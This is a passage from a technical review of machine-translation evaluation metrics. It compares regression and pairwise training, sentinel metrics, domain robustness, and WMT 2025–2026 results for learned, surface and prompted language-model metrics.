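| What the metric can absorb | What regression learns | What same-source pairs remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units and range | to give scores on that scale | the units themselves | their effect on the threshold and the margin |
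| Annotators' habits | roughly the average habit, plus noise | constant leniency, if one person rated both translations | uneven use of the scale and shared preferences |
| Score distribution | typical scores for a language, a year or a kind of sentence | whatever the two translations have in common | whatever differs between them, such as length |

### Units and range

Learning a protocol's units does little harm. *MetricX-23* (Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a regression metric trained first on DA ratings and then on MQM ratings. The best results came from z-normalised DA scores followed by raw MQM scores, even though the metric had to relearn the scale between stages, so a large pretrained model can apparently switch units without much trouble.

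The ends of the scale are harder to learn. An exact copy of the reference should get the top score, but after training on DA ratings the metric scored the copy above a machine translation only 31% of the time. Juraska and colleagues then added artificial examples that gave a copied reference the maximum score and an empty translation the minimum. When these examples equaled 1% of the DA data, the figure rose to 91%, but agreement on single segments fell slightly.

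A metric could learn from pairs that a copied reference is better than a machine translation, but not that the copy should score 100 points, because pairs have no units. The threshold and a rating-based margin can bring the units back into training.

### Annotators' habits

A metric's input doesn't identify who rated a translation, so it can't learn one annotator's strictness directly. If strict and lenient annotators rate similar texts, the differences in their strictness mostly act as noise. But if the strictest annotator rates all the legal texts, a regression metric will learn to give translations of legal texts low scores.

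Pairs avoid this problem if the same person rated both translations. Zouhar and colleagues had one annotator rate all the translations of each document for their study of unseen domains, so every pair built from their dataset would meet this condition.

Developers who use regression usually rely on z-normalisation instead. Juraska and colleagues trained one version of a 3.7-billion-parameter metric on raw DA scores and another on z-normalised DA scores, then tested both on WMT's 2022 MQM data. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with correlations multiplied by 100.

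| Measure | English–German, raw | English–German, z-scores | Chinese–English, raw | Chinese–English, z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments, Pearson across all sources | 43.5 | 47.1 | 38.8 | 42.9 |
| Segments, accuracy within each source | 60.0 | 59.6 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Systems, Pearson | 90.8 | 85.6 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| Systems, pairwise accuracy | 83.3 | 81.6 | 89.4 | 85.4 |

Juraska and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between segment-level and system-level performance, but the segment-level gain appears only in Pearson's correlation, which pools translations of different sources. Accuracy within each source fell slightly. Z-normalisation therefore helped the metric compare translations of different sentences but not rank translations of the same sentence, and same-source pairs train only the latter.

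Tan and Monz attribute this trade-off to both MetricX-23 and MetricX-24 and cite it as a reason to train on pairs. Their argument would be stronger if both ratings in each ReMedy pair came from the same annotator.

Z-normalisation also creates extreme values. If an annotator gives 100 points to 99 translations and 50 to one, the mean is 99.5 and the standard deviation is about 5, so the low score becomes −9.95. In the DA data, z-scores ran from about −17 to 5, and squared error gives such outliers a lot of weight. Limiting the z-scores to the range from −1 to 1 raised the Chinese–English segment correlation further, to 45.1, but lowered the English–German system correlation to 83.2.

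Normalising MQM scores lowered segment-level accuracy within each source from 60.8% to 59.7% for English–German and from 52.7% to 52.0% for Chinese–English. Juraska and colleagues suggest this may be because a few annotators had each rated different documents, in which case normalising would also remove real differences in quality.

This seems to conflict with Zouhar and colleagues, who had to normalise MQM scores because COMET's training was unstable without it. They attribute the instability to large differences between annotators. Yet the three MetricX runs on raw MQM scores gave similar results, with standard deviations of about 0.2 points in segment accuracy, so raw scores can work, at least with a different model and training settings. Zouhar and colleagues give no figures for the unstable runs, so the cause remains unclear.

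### The score distribution of a campaign

Average DA scores differ widely between language pairs, and a regression metric can learn these averages. Zouhar and colleagues tested this in their study of COMET's pitfalls by removing the lowest or highest quarter of the scores for one language pair and retraining the metric. They then scored the same test translations with each version, on a scale from 0 to 1.

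| Ratings removed from training | Average score, English–German | Average score, English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| lowest quarter of English–German | 0.790 | 0.770 |
| highest quarter of English–German | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| lowest quarter of English–Chinese | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| highest quarter of English–Chinese | 0.772 | 0.751 |

The test translations and the ratings left in the training data were the same in every version. The average score still moved by up to 0.02 in the language pair with missing ratings, and sometimes it moved in the other pair too. Each version has only one result, so the smallest shifts could be chance.

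In a second experiment, Zouhar and colleagues put the year of the WMT campaign in front of each translation during training. Average ratings had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. They then labeled the whole test set with a single year and changed only that year. The average predicted score was 0.737 with "2019" and 0.749 with "2021", so the label alone reproduced about 40% of the difference in average ratings between the two years.

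Zouhar and colleagues also conclude that the metric extrapolates the rise to later years, but their figures don't support this well. The labels from 2022 to 2025, which were not in the training data, gave scores between 0.739 and 0.747, all below the score for 2021.

Real translations don't have year labels, but their vocabulary or style could reveal the year. Training on pairs wouldn't teach a metric to use the label, because both translations in a pair would have the same one. Likewise, it wouldn't teach the metric that translations into German usually score higher than translations into Chinese.

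Pairing can't fix poor ratings, though. When Juraska and colleagues added the 2021 DA ratings to their training data, the segment correlation rose from 46.9 to 47.8 for English–German but fell from 45.1 to 43.3 for Chinese–English. They later got better results on most measures by keeping that year's ratings but leaving out all translations into English. If those ratings ordered the translations badly, pairs built from them would be in the wrong order too.

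### Metrics that never see the translation

How hard a sentence is to translate also affects its scores. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues measured how much a metric can gain from this alone in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2024). They trained three "sentinel" metrics, each given only one text: the source, the reference or the candidate translation. The source-only and reference-only sentinels can't assess a translation because they are never given it. The candidate-only sentinel can assess fluency but not accuracy.

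All three use the pretrained model XLM-R Large with a small scoring network on top. Perrella and colleagues trained them by regression, first on DA ratings from 2017 to 2020 and then on MQM ratings. They compared the three with the metrics entered in WMT's 2023 task, mainly using one correlation across all translations at once and another computed separately for each source sentence and then averaged. The table shows Pearson's correlation with human scores for Chinese–English. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to mark errors and is not trained on human ratings.

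| Metric | All translations together | Within each source |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.580 | 0.201 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 |
| chrF | 0.063 | 0.263 |

A metric that never sees a translation beats COMET and GPT-4 when correlation is computed over all translations together (first column). Its correlation is zero when computed within each source sentence (second column), because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. GEMBA-MQM ranks below all three sentinels in the first column but ties for first place in the second.

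Perrella and colleagues also computed the correlation separately for each translation system. Even then, a metric can correlate with the ratings by using only the source, since one system's translations all have different sources. The source-only sentinel reached a correlation of 0.561.

The effect varies between language pairs. The source-only sentinel scored higher than COMET for English–German (0.469 versus 0.432) but lower for Hebrew–English (0.334 versus 0.401).

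Perrella and colleagues argue that grading metrics on all translations together favours those trained on human ratings. The results mostly fit this claim, but a metric can also reflect difficulty without such training. Prism, given only the source, had a correlation of 0.223 across all the Chinese–English translations but 0.078 within each source. Perrella and colleagues suggest that this explains why this version of Prism had a moderate correlation on segments but a negative one on systems in WMT's 2023 results.

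COMET's scores for empty translations provide more direct evidence of a source shortcut. Empty translations are equally bad whatever the source, but Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET's scores for them varied a good deal with the source. For six of 2,075 English–Chinese sentences, the empty translation even scored higher than a real system's translation.

### Do the best metrics use the same shortcut?

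Four leading regression metrics, all versions of XCOMET or MetricX-23, correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel (0.69 to 0.75) than with human scores (0.63 to 0.65). Perrella and colleagues see this as a sign that the metrics may rely on spurious patterns, although they note that similar models trained on similar data would tend to agree anyway.

Difficult sentences really do get worse translations, so even a perfect metric would correlate with the source-only sentinel. Human scores correlate with it at 0.54, and the four metrics are well above that. But human scores contain random error, which lowers their correlation with the sentinel. If two independent ratings of the same translation correlated at 0.55, for example, error-free human scores would correlate with the sentinel at about 0.73 (0.54 divided by the square root of 0.55). The metrics' high correlations therefore can't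 prove that they rely on difficulty more than they should.

Translation length gives clearer evidence. XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored Chinese–English translations longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although annotators rated many of them perfect or nearly perfect. The metric had learned a real tendency, since longer translations contain more errors on average, but it also gave lower scores to long translations without errors. Google's later MetricX-24 includes artificial examples of perfect translations several sentences long, which should reduce this bias, according to Hugging Face's *MetricX-24 (XXL)* page.

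Information about difficulty can be useful. Lavie and colleagues report that WMT used a source-only difficulty estimator to choose harder test sentences for its 2025 campaign. Such an estimator could also help a translation company decide which sentences to check first. This information becomes a problem when a metric gives an excellent translation a low score because the source was hard.

### Why a source-only shortcut gains nothing from pairs

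A pairwise loss doesn't change if a metric adds the same amount to the scores of both translations of a source. A metric therefore can't lower this loss by learning how hard each source is, but it can lower a regression loss that way. In the earlier example, a hard legal sentence has translations rated 45 and 15, and an easy sentence has translations rated 98 and 68. The table uses this example to compare two metrics that ignore the translations. The Bradley–Terry loss is computed without a margin.

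| Prediction | Mean squared error | Bradley–Terry loss per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 56.5 for all four translations | 927 | 0.69 |
| 30 for the legal sentence, 83 for the easy one | 225 | 0.69 |

A metric that learns only which sentence is harder to translate removes three quarters of the squared error. Its scores have a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings, but it can't distinguish better from worse translations of either sentence. The pairwise loss stays at 0.69, the value for random guessing.

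But the pairwise loss doesn't penalise a shortcut just because it doesn't reward it, so a metric that already has such a bias, perhaps from an earlier stage of regression training, can keep it. The bias will affect comparisons between translations of different sentences, though not between translations of the same sentence.

A rating-based margin can also reintroduce the effect of sentence difficulty. If ratings are more spread out for hard sentences than for easy ones, the margins will be wider too, and the metric can learn from the source how far apart to put its scores. This would change the gap between two translations' scores, but not which one scores higher.

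### Shortcuts in the translation itself

A feature that differs between the two translations doesn't cancel. Suppose the shorter translation is the better one in 60% of the training pairs. A metric that uses only length can then order 60% of the pairs correctly, and it can lower its average Bradley–Terry loss from 0.693 to 0.673 by scoring the shorter translation 0.41 higher in every pair. This reduction is small, but training will still favour the shortcut until the metric learns to use better evidence of quality.

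Pairs do remove the part of the length effect that comes from the source sentence. A long sentence usually has long translations and more opportunities for error, but this affects both members of a pair. Differences in length between translations of the same sentence remain.

The candidate-only sentinel's Chinese–English correlation fell from 0.580 to 0.201 when Perrella and colleagues compared only translations of the same source. Most of its original correlation therefore came from detecting difficult sentences through their translations. Its score of 0.201 is about the same as BLEU's 0.208, even though BLEU uses the reference.

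The pattern was similar on WMT's 2024 data. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), the source-only and reference-only sentinels score exactly zero on two of four segment-level measures, while the candidate-only sentinel scores 0.298 and 0.223.

Fluency is part of quality, so this is not entirely a shortcut. But a candidate-only metric would give a high score to a fluent mistranslation such as "The dog stayed outside". Perrella and colleagues trained their sentinels only by regression, so we don't know how well a candidate-only metric trained on pairs would do. Testing one would show how much of the ordering in the pairs a metric can learn without checking the meaning.

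A developer could make the metric rely less on length by choosing pairs so that the longer translation is rated higher half the time. But this might also hide useful information, because a translation that is much too short has often left something out.

### Fitting the share of ties

A metric can also fit the score distribution while it is being graded. WMT uses the test set to choose each metric's threshold for tie calibration. The share of pairs that annotators scored equally ranges from 15% to 53% across WMT test sets, so the best threshold also varies.

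Perrella and colleagues showed that this favours metrics with finely graded scores. GEMBA-MQM gives whole-number penalties, so many of its scores are tied before calibration. When the researchers added tiny random amounts to its scores, calibration could keep or break those ties, depending on which gave higher accuracy. The noisy version did significantly better on test sets with few human ties, although the noise contains no information about quality. On a test set with no human ties, the noisy version would have ranked second and the original second to last.

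Choosing the threshold on separate data didn't fully solve the problem, because finely graded metrics did worse instead when the share of ties in that data was very different from the share in the test set. ReMedy, PEAR and most regression metrics all produce finely graded scores, so this bias matters more when comparing them with prompted language models than when comparing them with each other.

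### The price of pairs

A publisher might want to release every translation that an annotator would call "good". Human scores make this possible under WMT's 2025 instructions for ESA, which describe 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". A regression metric trained on these scores can learn to predict 66 for a good translation. A metric trained only on pairs can't learn which score means "good", because its scores have no fixed zero point. For the same reason, scores from two pair-trained metrics can't be compared directly.

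However, regression offers less protection than it seems to. Unbabel's developers warn in their documentation page *COMET Metrics* that scores from two COMET models aren't comparable, even if both models learned from the same kind of human judgement. Two of the five models they list give lower scores to better translations, because they predict how much editing a translation needs. Zouhar and colleagues advise against relying on COMET scores averaged over several language pairs, since each pair has its own range. They suggest also reporting how many language pairs each system wins.

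Fixed cutoffs are unreliable too. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal and Farinhas (2024) tested whether metrics can identify translations in which annotators found no errors. They found that the metrics often overestimate or underestimate quality. A score of 0.9 from a regression metric is at best a rough estimate of a human score.

WMT's segment-level test doesn't measure this ability, because it compares translations only within each source. Perrella and colleagues recommend such comparisons because they don't reward predicting quality from the source alone, but the researchers acknowledge the gap and leave a fairer test of absolute quality to future work. WMT's 2025 task also included two sentinels as baselines.

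### Does ReMedy's rescaling restore the meaning?

ReMedy's conversion of raw scores to σ(r/τ) makes them look like human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. To spread the scores evenly over the 20 bins, Tan and Monz choose the τ that gives the highest entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₂₀ log p₂₀)

Here pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The entropy is 0 if all the scores fall into one bin and about 3.0 (ln 20) if they are spread evenly across the 20 bins. A large τ separates high scores, as in the earlier example, while a small τ separates scores near the middle. For example, raw scores of −0.76 and 0.52 become 0.32 and 0.63 at τ = 1, but 0.25 and 0.68 at τ = 0.7.

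This procedure uses no human ratings, so it can't restore the missing meaning. A raw score of 2.25 becomes 0.78 with τ = 1.8, the value Tan and Monz found for the strong English–German systems, but 0.96 with τ = 0.7, the value for their more varied set. A publisher with a cutoff of 0.9 would reject the translation with τ = 1.8 and accept the same translation with τ = 0.7.

The spreading is limited because a raw score of zero always becomes 0.5, so positive raw scores can't move into the lower half of the scale. Most raw scores for the English–German systems were between 4 and 6, which τ = 1.8 turns into scores from about 0.90 to 0.97, filling two of the 20 bins instead of one.

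Tan and Monz acknowledge that the calibration "only serves for normalization purposes". It is useful for display and can help with ties, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a person would give the translation 90 points.

To give the scores that meaning, a developer would have to collect human ratings for some translations and fit a curve from the metric's scores to those ratings. This would deliberately bring back the annotators' scale after the metric has learned to rank. A single curve can correct the average level and spread of the scores, but not a zero point that shifts from one source sentence to the next, so the developer would need to check the curve on translations of new sentences before using it to set a cutoff.

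## Do metrics trained on human ratings hold up in new domains and languages?

After WMT's 2022 metrics task, the organisers wrote, "Neural fine-tuned metrics are not only better, but also robust to different domains" (quoted in Zouhar et al.). Their test covered news, social media, conversation and e-commerce. But WMT reuses domains such as news from year to year, so the metrics had already trained on ratings of similar texts. Later studies found that learned metrics lose much, and sometimes all, of their advantage over simpler ones on less familiar texts and languages.

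### A test on medical abstracts

To study unseen domains, Zouhar and colleagues used translations of academic abstracts by 21 systems from WMT's 2021 biomedical task. Linguists with medical experience marked errors under MQM, producing about 25,000 judgements in 11 language pairs. The researchers also replaced the original references, because non-native speakers or machines may have written some of them. Professional translators wrote the new references, other annotators checked them for errors, and another group of translators corrected those errors.

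The abstracts share less vocabulary with WMT's domains than those domains share with each other, and the errors in their translations are different too.

| | WMT 2022 | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| Segments without errors | 45% | 72% |
| Average penalty for a segment with errors | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Share of errors that are major or critical | 26% | 52% |
| Share of errors in fluency | 47% | 66% |
| Share of errors in accuracy | 44% | 18% |

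Averaged over all segments, the penalty is about 2.3 for WMT and 2.1 for biomedicine. The translations are about equally good overall, but the biomedical errors are rarer and more serious.

Raw correlations are hard to compare across domains because a metric's correlation depends on how many translations are perfect and how much the rest differ. The researchers therefore measured how far each metric's Kendall correlation exceeded the average for three surface metrics: BLEU, chrF and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. For example, if the surface metrics average 0.20 on WMT and 0.25 in biomedicine, and a learned metric gets 0.30 and 0.28, the learned metric's gain falls from 0.10 to 0.03.

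The learned metrics (COMET, BLEURT and the similar UniTE) outperformed the surface metrics by much less in biomedicine than on WMT, and in some cases did worse than them. BERTScore and Prism, which use no human ratings, had no such drop. Metrics that prompt a large language model also dropped a lot. The language models' developers hadn't published the training data, so it may have included WMT's data. If it didn't, training on ratings can't be the only cause of the drop.

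### Does the rating stage cause the drop?

COMET trains on DA ratings, then on MQM ratings. Zouhar and colleagues retrained it with different numbers of passes over each set to find out which stage was responsible. The table shows some of the resulting Kendall correlations.

| Passes over DA | Passes over MQM | WMT test | Biomedical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.285 | 0.234 |
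| 1 | 0 | 0.324 | 0.282 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.323 | 0.270 |

COMET's correlation on biomedical translations barely falls, even after eight passes over the MQM ratings, so COMET isn't losing an ability it once had. If it had first learned to judge biomedical translations and then overfitted to WMT, the correlation would have risen and then dropped sharply.

To test whether the pretrained model was the problem, the researchers further trained XLM-R Large, which both COMET and BERTScore use, on biomedical text and rebuilt both metrics on it. BERTScore improved on the biomedical test, but COMET didn't. Prism also improved with a better translation model. They conclude that training on DA and MQM ratings, rather than a weak pretrained model, limits COMET in biomedicine.

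In the retraining table, one pass over WMT's direct assessment ratings raised the correlation by 0.211 in biomedicine and by 0.206 on WMT, so the ratings helped about equally in both domains. The correlations before training mean little, because the scoring network begins with random weights. COMET's shortfall appears only in comparison with the surface metrics, which agreed with annotators better in biomedicine than on WMT.

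The study assumes that a change of domain doesn't affect surface metrics because they have no trained parameters, but their accuracy still depends on the texts and the references. A medical term often has only one accepted translation, which makes word matching more reliable, and these references had gone through an extra round of correction. Both factors would also help BERTScore and Prism, which compare the output with the reference, but would help a prompted language model less. This explanation fits the results about as well as the one based on ratings, and both could be true.

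COMET was still the best metric in biomedicine in absolute terms, so the study is no reason to return to BLEU. The study covers only one new domain, and it doesn't test rankings of whole systems because too few systems took part. It also doesn't test metrics trained on pairs. The closest evidence on those comes from T5Score, which got worse at ranking summaries after margin training on translation ratings.

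### Using human agreement as the yardstick

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compares metrics' agreement with annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. It covers news, which is in WMT's training data, and two technical domains that aren't in that data. In each of three language pairs, the same annotators rated the same six systems in all three domains, for a total of 18,800 annotations, so a difference between domains can't come from a change of annotators or systems.

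How good a metric's agreement with annotators is depends on how well annotators agree with each other. Suppose a metric agrees with annotators at 0.65 on both news and chemistry, while two annotators agree with each other at 0.65 on news and 0.80 on chemistry. The metric then matches a person on news but falls well short of one on chemistry.

On single segments, the metrics seemed robust to the change of domain, with agreement of up to 0.69, but most of this robustness disappeared once the researchers accounted for disagreement among annotators. Averaging several people's ratings raised human agreement by up to 0.11. On chemical texts, the metrics reached agreement of 0.78 to 0.83 and the humans 0.96. These values are above the segment-level maximum, so they presumably describe rankings of whole systems. Six systems form only 15 pairs, so a few pairs could account for much of the difference.

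Schmidt and colleagues don't rely on surface metrics as a baseline, so their result supports the biomedical one without sharing its main weakness.

### Adding ratings from the new domain

The most direct remedy is to train on some ratings from the new domain. Zouhar and colleagues set aside about a quarter of their biomedical ratings for this. COMET's correlation on the biomedical test rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 of these ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000, averaged over eight training runs. The first 1,000 ratings produced more than 60% of the gain. COMET's design can therefore handle medical text if it is trained on suitable examples.

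Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable assessment of one English–German system takes about a thousand expert ratings. Adapting the metric makes sense if a team will use it many times, but a team that wants to compare two systems just once would do better to have people rate both.

It isn't clear whether COMET learned about medical language from the new ratings or learned which errors these annotators consider serious, because the test ratings came from the same annotation project. A developer could separate the two by having the medical annotators rate ordinary news and training on those ratings instead. Any improvement on the medical test would then come from the annotators' habits. Learning their priorities may be useful to a publisher who employs them, but it would be overfitting to their scale if the metric is used to support a general claim about translation quality.

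*Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026), defines a domain by where its data came from, because topic labels are too vague. For example, "medical" could mean a clinical report or a public health leaflet. This definition is easy to apply, but a dataset from a new source can differ in topic, style and annotators all at once.

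In a thesis on reference-free metrics, Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami argues that these metrics are especially vulnerable to a change of domain because they depend on scarce rated data. The thesis reports that combining training on in-domain data with data augmentation, which adds artificial examples, makes the metrics more robust. The combination also helps in zero-shot settings, where the metric has no training data for the case being tested.

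Post-edits, the corrections that translators make to machine output, are another source of in-domain data. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists LocQE in the conference programme, a method by Haemmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker that uses post-edits to adapt reference-free metrics to localisation (translating products such as software for a particular market). Many translation companies already have post-edits. In principle, each one also gives a relative-rank pair without anyone assigning a score, because the corrected version should be better than the original. But translators also make changes to follow house style, and these pairs never show which of two machine translations is better.

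### WMT's 2025 test

In November 2025, WMT published a much harder test than in earlier years. Lavie and colleagues evaluated 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, including translation from English into Maasai, Bhojpuri and Egyptian Arabic. The sources included short stories, news, social media posts and speech transcripts. The organisers chose texts for their difficulty and used paragraph-length segments. The table shows selected results, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references. The system column gives soft pairwise accuracy, and the segment column gives pairwise accuracy with tie calibration.

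| Metric | Type | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | surface overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25, with references | learned | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | learned, sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| GPT-4.1 | prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
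| Claude 4 | prompted language model | 0.833 | 0.352 |

YiSi-1, which works much like BERTScore but gives more weight to rare words, ranked first on segments, followed by chrF and BERTScore. The differences between the three were statistically significant. Learned metrics had led in previous years. Here they trailed by a small margin on segments, with COMET-22 1.9 percentage points behind YiSi-1, but by 8.2 points on whole systems.

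Large language models were the best at ranking systems but did poorly at scoring individual segments, where GPT-4.1 came slightly below a sentinel metric that never sees the source. The segment measure may exaggerate their weakness, because they tend to give round scores, which produce many ties that ESA annotators did not give. Averaging hundreds of segment scores into a system score largely removes this problem. Claude 4 could hardly have ranked systems so well if its segment scores were as uninformative as its segment-level result of 0.352 suggests.

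Surface metrics need reference translations, so they couldn't be used for English–Italian and English–Maasai, which had none. On these two language pairs, MetricX-25 scored 0.514 at the segment level, close to the best result of 0.528. At the system level it scored only 0.583, well below the 0.764 of GEMBA-V2, which prompts GPT-4.1 mini.

### Possible causes of the 2025 result

Lavie and colleagues don't settle on a cause but suggest several, including difficult sources, longer segments, fewer segments per language pair, and a wider range of languages and translation quality. They did rule out soft pairwise accuracy as the cause of the system-level result, since plain pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same scores (0.783 for chrF and 0.701 for COMET-22).

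Some systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The organisers tested whether metrics could detect catastrophic translations, defined as those with an ESA score below 10. For each metric, they picked the cutoff with the best F1 score, which combines the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged with the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic.

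| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| MetricX-25, with references | 79% | 47% | 51% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |

The Arabic scores look good only because catastrophic translations were so common. Many metrics scored exactly 76%, the score a program would get by flagging every translation if about 61% were catastrophic. COMET-22 scored barely higher. COMET-22 also did badly on Bhojpuri and Serbian, but so did chrF, so a failure to spot the wrong language or script doesn't explain why chrF beat COMET-22 overall.

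Some language problems may have causes other than human ratings. A paper by John Salvin and Hingmire in the 2026 programme addresses a bias in COMET's scores for Indic languages that comes from its tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens.

WMT's segments were single sentences until 2024 (WMT, 2026), so learned metrics had little training on paragraphs. XCOMET was already known to score long translations too low. If length were the main problem, splitting the paragraphs should help. SEGALE-QE, which extends MetricX to long texts, splits the source and the translation into sentences, aligns them and scores each one. Its segment accuracy was 0.509, below the 0.524 of the reference-free MetricX-25, which doesn't use this procedure. The two metrics differ in other ways, though. SEGALE-QE gives the worst possible score to any sentence that seems to be missing or added, which could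 be too harsh for a free translation of a short story.

Annotators used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two, while most of the training ratings were DA or MQM. This mismatch in units is unlikely to explain the result. rankedCOMET converted COMET-22's scores into ranks within each language pair, which removes the original units, and its segment accuracy was still 0.539. MetricX-25 was given an input specifying whether to predict a DA-style or an MQM score, and it did no better. ESA annotators might still care about different errors than the annotators who rated the training data, and rescaling can't correct for that.

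Annotators ranked the human reference above every system in five language pairs, but only around the middle in English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German. Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's system-level results in these two groups. With the weaker references, YiSi-1's score was 0.163 lower and chrF's was 0.152 lower, but COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower. YiSi-1's lead over COMET-22 was therefore 0.12 smaller with the weaker references. That is more than its average lead of 0.08, so the lead may have depended largely on good references.

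The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reference quality from the effect of language. Russian, Chinese and German have strong translation systems, which makes a reference more likely to end up in the middle of the ranking, but they also have many ratings for metrics to train on. COMET-22 may have held up better in these languages because of that training data rather than because it is robust to weak references. The organisers also report this breakdown only at the system level, so it can't explain the segment-level order.

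The choice of segments may also have favoured surface metrics, although the organisers don't list this as a cause. To make the most of the annotators' time, they used only the half of the inputs that systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. This removed many inputs for which chrF would have shown little difference between translations. Some developers had also tuned their translation systems on metrics like COMET, which makes those metrics less reliable, as the next section explains.

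Of these causes, reference quality has the most support, but none has been isolated. The organisers don't describe any of the main entries as trained on pairs, so the 2025 results don't show whether pairwise training would have helped.

### Did the reversal last?

WMT changed the test again for its 2026 conference. WMT (2026) lists 21 language pairs and asks participants to prioritize eight of them. Annotators used the protocol in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), which shows several translations of the same text on one screen. Unlike in ordinary ESA, they score in steps of 5 and have a detailed description of each score range. For example, a score of 65 to 80 means the translation is "good" and needs only light proofreading.

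WMT showed annotators three translations at a time, so the same person rated all the translations on a screen, which the older DARR pairs didn't guarantee. The references also changed, from translations that professionals wrote from scratch in 2025 to machine translations that people had edited or that a program had selected and checked.

The segment measure was now Pairwise Difference Pearson, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* introduced. For each pair of translations of the same source, it takes the difference between the metric's scores and the difference between the human scores, then computes Pearson's correlation between the two sets of differences. Putting two nearly equal translations in the wrong order lowers the correlation only slightly, while giving similar scores to translations of very different quality lowers it a lot.

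*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces part of the official results for the eight priority pairs.

| Metric | Type | Segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | prompted language model | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | prompted language model | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | surface overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| XCOMET-XXL | learned | 0.540 | 0.822 |
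| BERTScore | embedding similarity | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi-22 | learned, reference-free | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The reversal has only partly lasted. Surface and embedding metrics used to lead at the segment level, but language models are now far ahead at both the segment and system levels. COMET-22 is slightly ahead of chrF on segments, and BERTScore has fallen well below both. But chrF, which is not trained, still ranks systems better than the learned metric COMET-22 and beats the much larger XCOMET-XXL, also a learned metric, at both levels.

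These rows omit MetricX, so they don't show how the strongest learned metrics did. They also omit YiSi-1, the segment-level winner in 2025. The subtitle of the organisers' 2026 findings paper, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", suggests that the largest commercial models weren't the only ones to do well.

At least two things could explain the rise of language models at the segment level. The 2026 models are much stronger than GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and the new measure also suits them better. Suppose annotators give two translations 90 and 85 and a model gives both 90. The 2025 measure counts this pair as wrong, while the new one counts a missed difference of five points, which matters little beside pairs 50 points apart. Scoring the 2025 data with the new measure would show how much of the rise comes from the measure.

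Language models can also score translations more consistently than people and still repeat the same mistakes. *Hy-MT3* compares ten professional annotators with TransRubric, which prompts language models to check a translation against a list of error types. All ten annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and TransRubric scored each translation ten times. The standard deviation of each translation's scores averaged 15.6 points among the annotators and 3.3 among TransRubric's runs. But TransRubric ordered only 59.9% of pairs the same way as the expert-revised scores, compared with an average of 54.7% for the annotators.

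WMT's results are also better evidence about new languages than about specialised domains. Prompted language models lost much of their advantage in the biomedical study too, but those models were several generations older than current ones. A team working with medical or legal texts would need some expert ratings of its own to find out whether current models still have this problem.

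## Do these metrics hold up on new systems and on systems tuned to please them?

Learned metrics are trained on ratings of older translation systems but used to judge new ones. They have worked fairly well on translations by large language models but are less reliable at distinguishing between the best few systems. They are least reliable when a developer has used a metric to train a system or choose its output, because that system's translations then tend to score higher than their quality justifies.

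### Systems stronger than those in the ratings

In their report on WMT's 2019 metrics task, subtitled "Segment-Level and Strong MT Systems Pose Big Challenges", Ma and colleagues found that metrics that agreed well with annotators across all systems often agreed much less with them on the top few.

A metric's correlation with true quality inevitably drops somewhat when the systems are close together. Suppose the systems' true average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the metric's averages contain a random error with a standard deviation of 4. The correlation is then 0.93. Among top systems whose true averages have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same metric has a correlation of 0.45, because its errors, though no larger than before, now have twice the standard deviation of the true averages.

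COMET-RANK, the version of COMET that learns from pairs, did worse than a regression version on the top five systems in WMT's 2020 task, although Rei and colleagues had earlier presented the original COMET as robust to high-performing systems.

In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested three reference-free metrics on the 2025 ratings to find one that could pick good machine translations to serve as references in WMT's 2026 task. They took the translation that annotators had rated highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs and correlated these translations' ESA scores with each metric's scores. They also measured how often each metric ordered two translations correctly.

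| Metric | Correlation on the best translations | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.495 | 58.3% |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.166 | 55.9% |
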